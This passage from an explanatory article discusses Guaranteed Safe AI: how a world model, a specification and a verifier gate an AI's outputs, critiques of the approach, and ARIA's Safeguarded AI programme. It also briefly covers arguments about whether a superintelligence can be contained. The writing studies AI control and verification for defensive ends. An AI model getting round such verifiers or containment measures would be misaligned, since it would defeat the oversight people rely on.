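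- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the system or its output meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI can propose any output, but only outputs that pass the verifier are used. In the small level with one key and two doors, the rules about keys and doors are the world model, "the player can reach the exit" is the specification, and the solver is the verifier. The world model of a level can be exact because the rules define the level completely.

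Dalrymple and colleagues describe applications that vary widely in difficulty. One of the easier ones is translating a program from the programming language C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to do the same thing as the original and to have none of the security flaws on a given list. The world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. A much harder application is an AI that proposes ways to stabilise the climate, which would need a model of how the climate responds to each intervention.

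They rank versions of each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows some of the levels.

| Part | Weak version | Stronger version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
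| Specification | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties | Everything that people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automated search for inputs that cause failures | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

A chatbot with a learned judge has a specification near the weak end of the range. Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier that at least limits how much it leaves unchecked, which ordinary testing doesn't do. As historical support, they point out that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering theory cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence that models of the world can make things much safer, but Dickson notes that engineers' figures of this kind are estimates, not guarantees.

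### Objections to the world model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that formal verification only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time working out which specific dangers worry them and why each would or wouldn't arise.

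Dickson illustrates the gap with the Perseverance Mars rover, whose engineers used formal verification to guarantee that software bugs wouldn't make it fail. By one estimate, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%. Living things are much harder to model than rovers. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

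Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the verifier has proved a plan of n steps safe according to the model, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. The plan then stays safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.1%, the formula gives about 90% for a plan of 100 steps, but only 37% for 1,000 steps. The formula is correct, but using it requires a value for ε. In most real settings, finding that value means comparing the model's predictions with what happens, which has the same problems as sampling.

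Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which it could not do unless the world could be modelled accurately. That seems right, but the accurate model might exist only inside a neural network, where nobody can audit it. They themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest listing a range of things that people might do and verifying safety for all of them.

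Nora Ammann, another co-author, develops this idea in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann explains that the model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact. For example, a model can correctly bound a temperature below 50 without predicting its value, and that bound is enough to prove that a machine that fails at 60 won't overheat. A critic replied under the post that it was "risible" to expect such models to be both sound and useful for safety properties that matter, and called the whole proposal "vaporware".

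The main difficulty is how broad a sound model has to be. For example, a sound model of a street might allow any pedestrian to step into the road at any moment. A verifier using that model might approve a car only if it drove at walking pace. A narrower model would let the verifier approve normal speeds, but it would be wrong whenever somebody did something it left out.

How much a world model has to cover depends on the specification. In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, one critic argued that a world model able to tell safe code from code with an undiscovered security flaw would need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI it checks. A defender replied that the model only has to predict what the specification mentions. Engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a certain size without modelling the earth's climate. Each argument holds for some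 specifications. A fairly small model is enough to check that an AI never communicates outside a particular channel, but checking that it never misinforms anyone requires modelling almost everything.

A narrower specification can help, as the argument about DNA shows. Machines can make DNA to order, and both Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds consider proving a new sequence harmless to be far beyond current biology. Steve Omohundro, a third co-author, replied under Ammann's post that he had never proposed this. In his version, a biosafety board lists the permitted sequences, and the proof shows only that the machine can't make anything else. This is much more plausible, but it is a retreat from an example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, in which an AI verifies for each sequence that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. It also leaves people to decide which sequences are safe, which is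 the hardest judgement, much as game designers playtest hand-made rooms and let a program connect them.

Dickson also asks how anyone could know that a proof describes the system in front of them. A user who receives a proof that a chatbot is safe can't tell whether that chatbot is the one answering over the internet. This is a serious problem for proofs about whole systems, but it doesn't affect a certificate, such as a playthrough or a mathematical proof, for a single output, because the user can check the output they received.

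A broader objection comes from the theory of computation. A paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, discussed in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* from the Cambridge research centre CSER, argues that nobody can mathematically ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never acts unsafely. But a designer can reject every case that the verifier fails to settle, as with levels for the undecidable Mario games. The argument therefore doesn't imply that people can't design complex AI systems without unintended consequences, as many popular summaries assumed.

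### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple launched it, and Ammann has since taken over as director. It originally had three parts: building tools for modelling and verification, developing AI that could use them, and applying the results to physical systems such as energy grids.

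In November 2025 the programme dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI. Dalrymple told ARIA (2025) that he expected ordinary frontier models to have many of the necessary abilities soon. He also thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would have been successful.

The programme later cancelled its second round of funding for physical applications and moved its main demonstrations to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme originally planned to show that AI could be useful through a much safer channel than an open chatbot. That plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA considers disproved. Eight new projects now share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove the security of production software and hardware, including code that runs on millions of Android devices.

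The physical projects from the first round are continuing to their planned end, and the results ARIA describes are mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test them. In its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* of May 2026, ARIA still lists supply chains, energy grids and clinical trials among the areas it hopes to reach.

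These changes fit Dickson's 2024 prediction that AI would help more with proving things than with modelling the world. AI-written proofs now run to millions of lines, so the verifier is no longer the obvious bottleneck. Cybersecurity is also closer to level generation than an energy grid is, because a program's behaviour follows from written rules. But ARIA said it made the move because of the speed of AI progress, so the move isn't evidence that the physical models failed. The programme has not yet run a large practical test of the most disputed claim, that a world model can support strong guarantees about people and physical systems.
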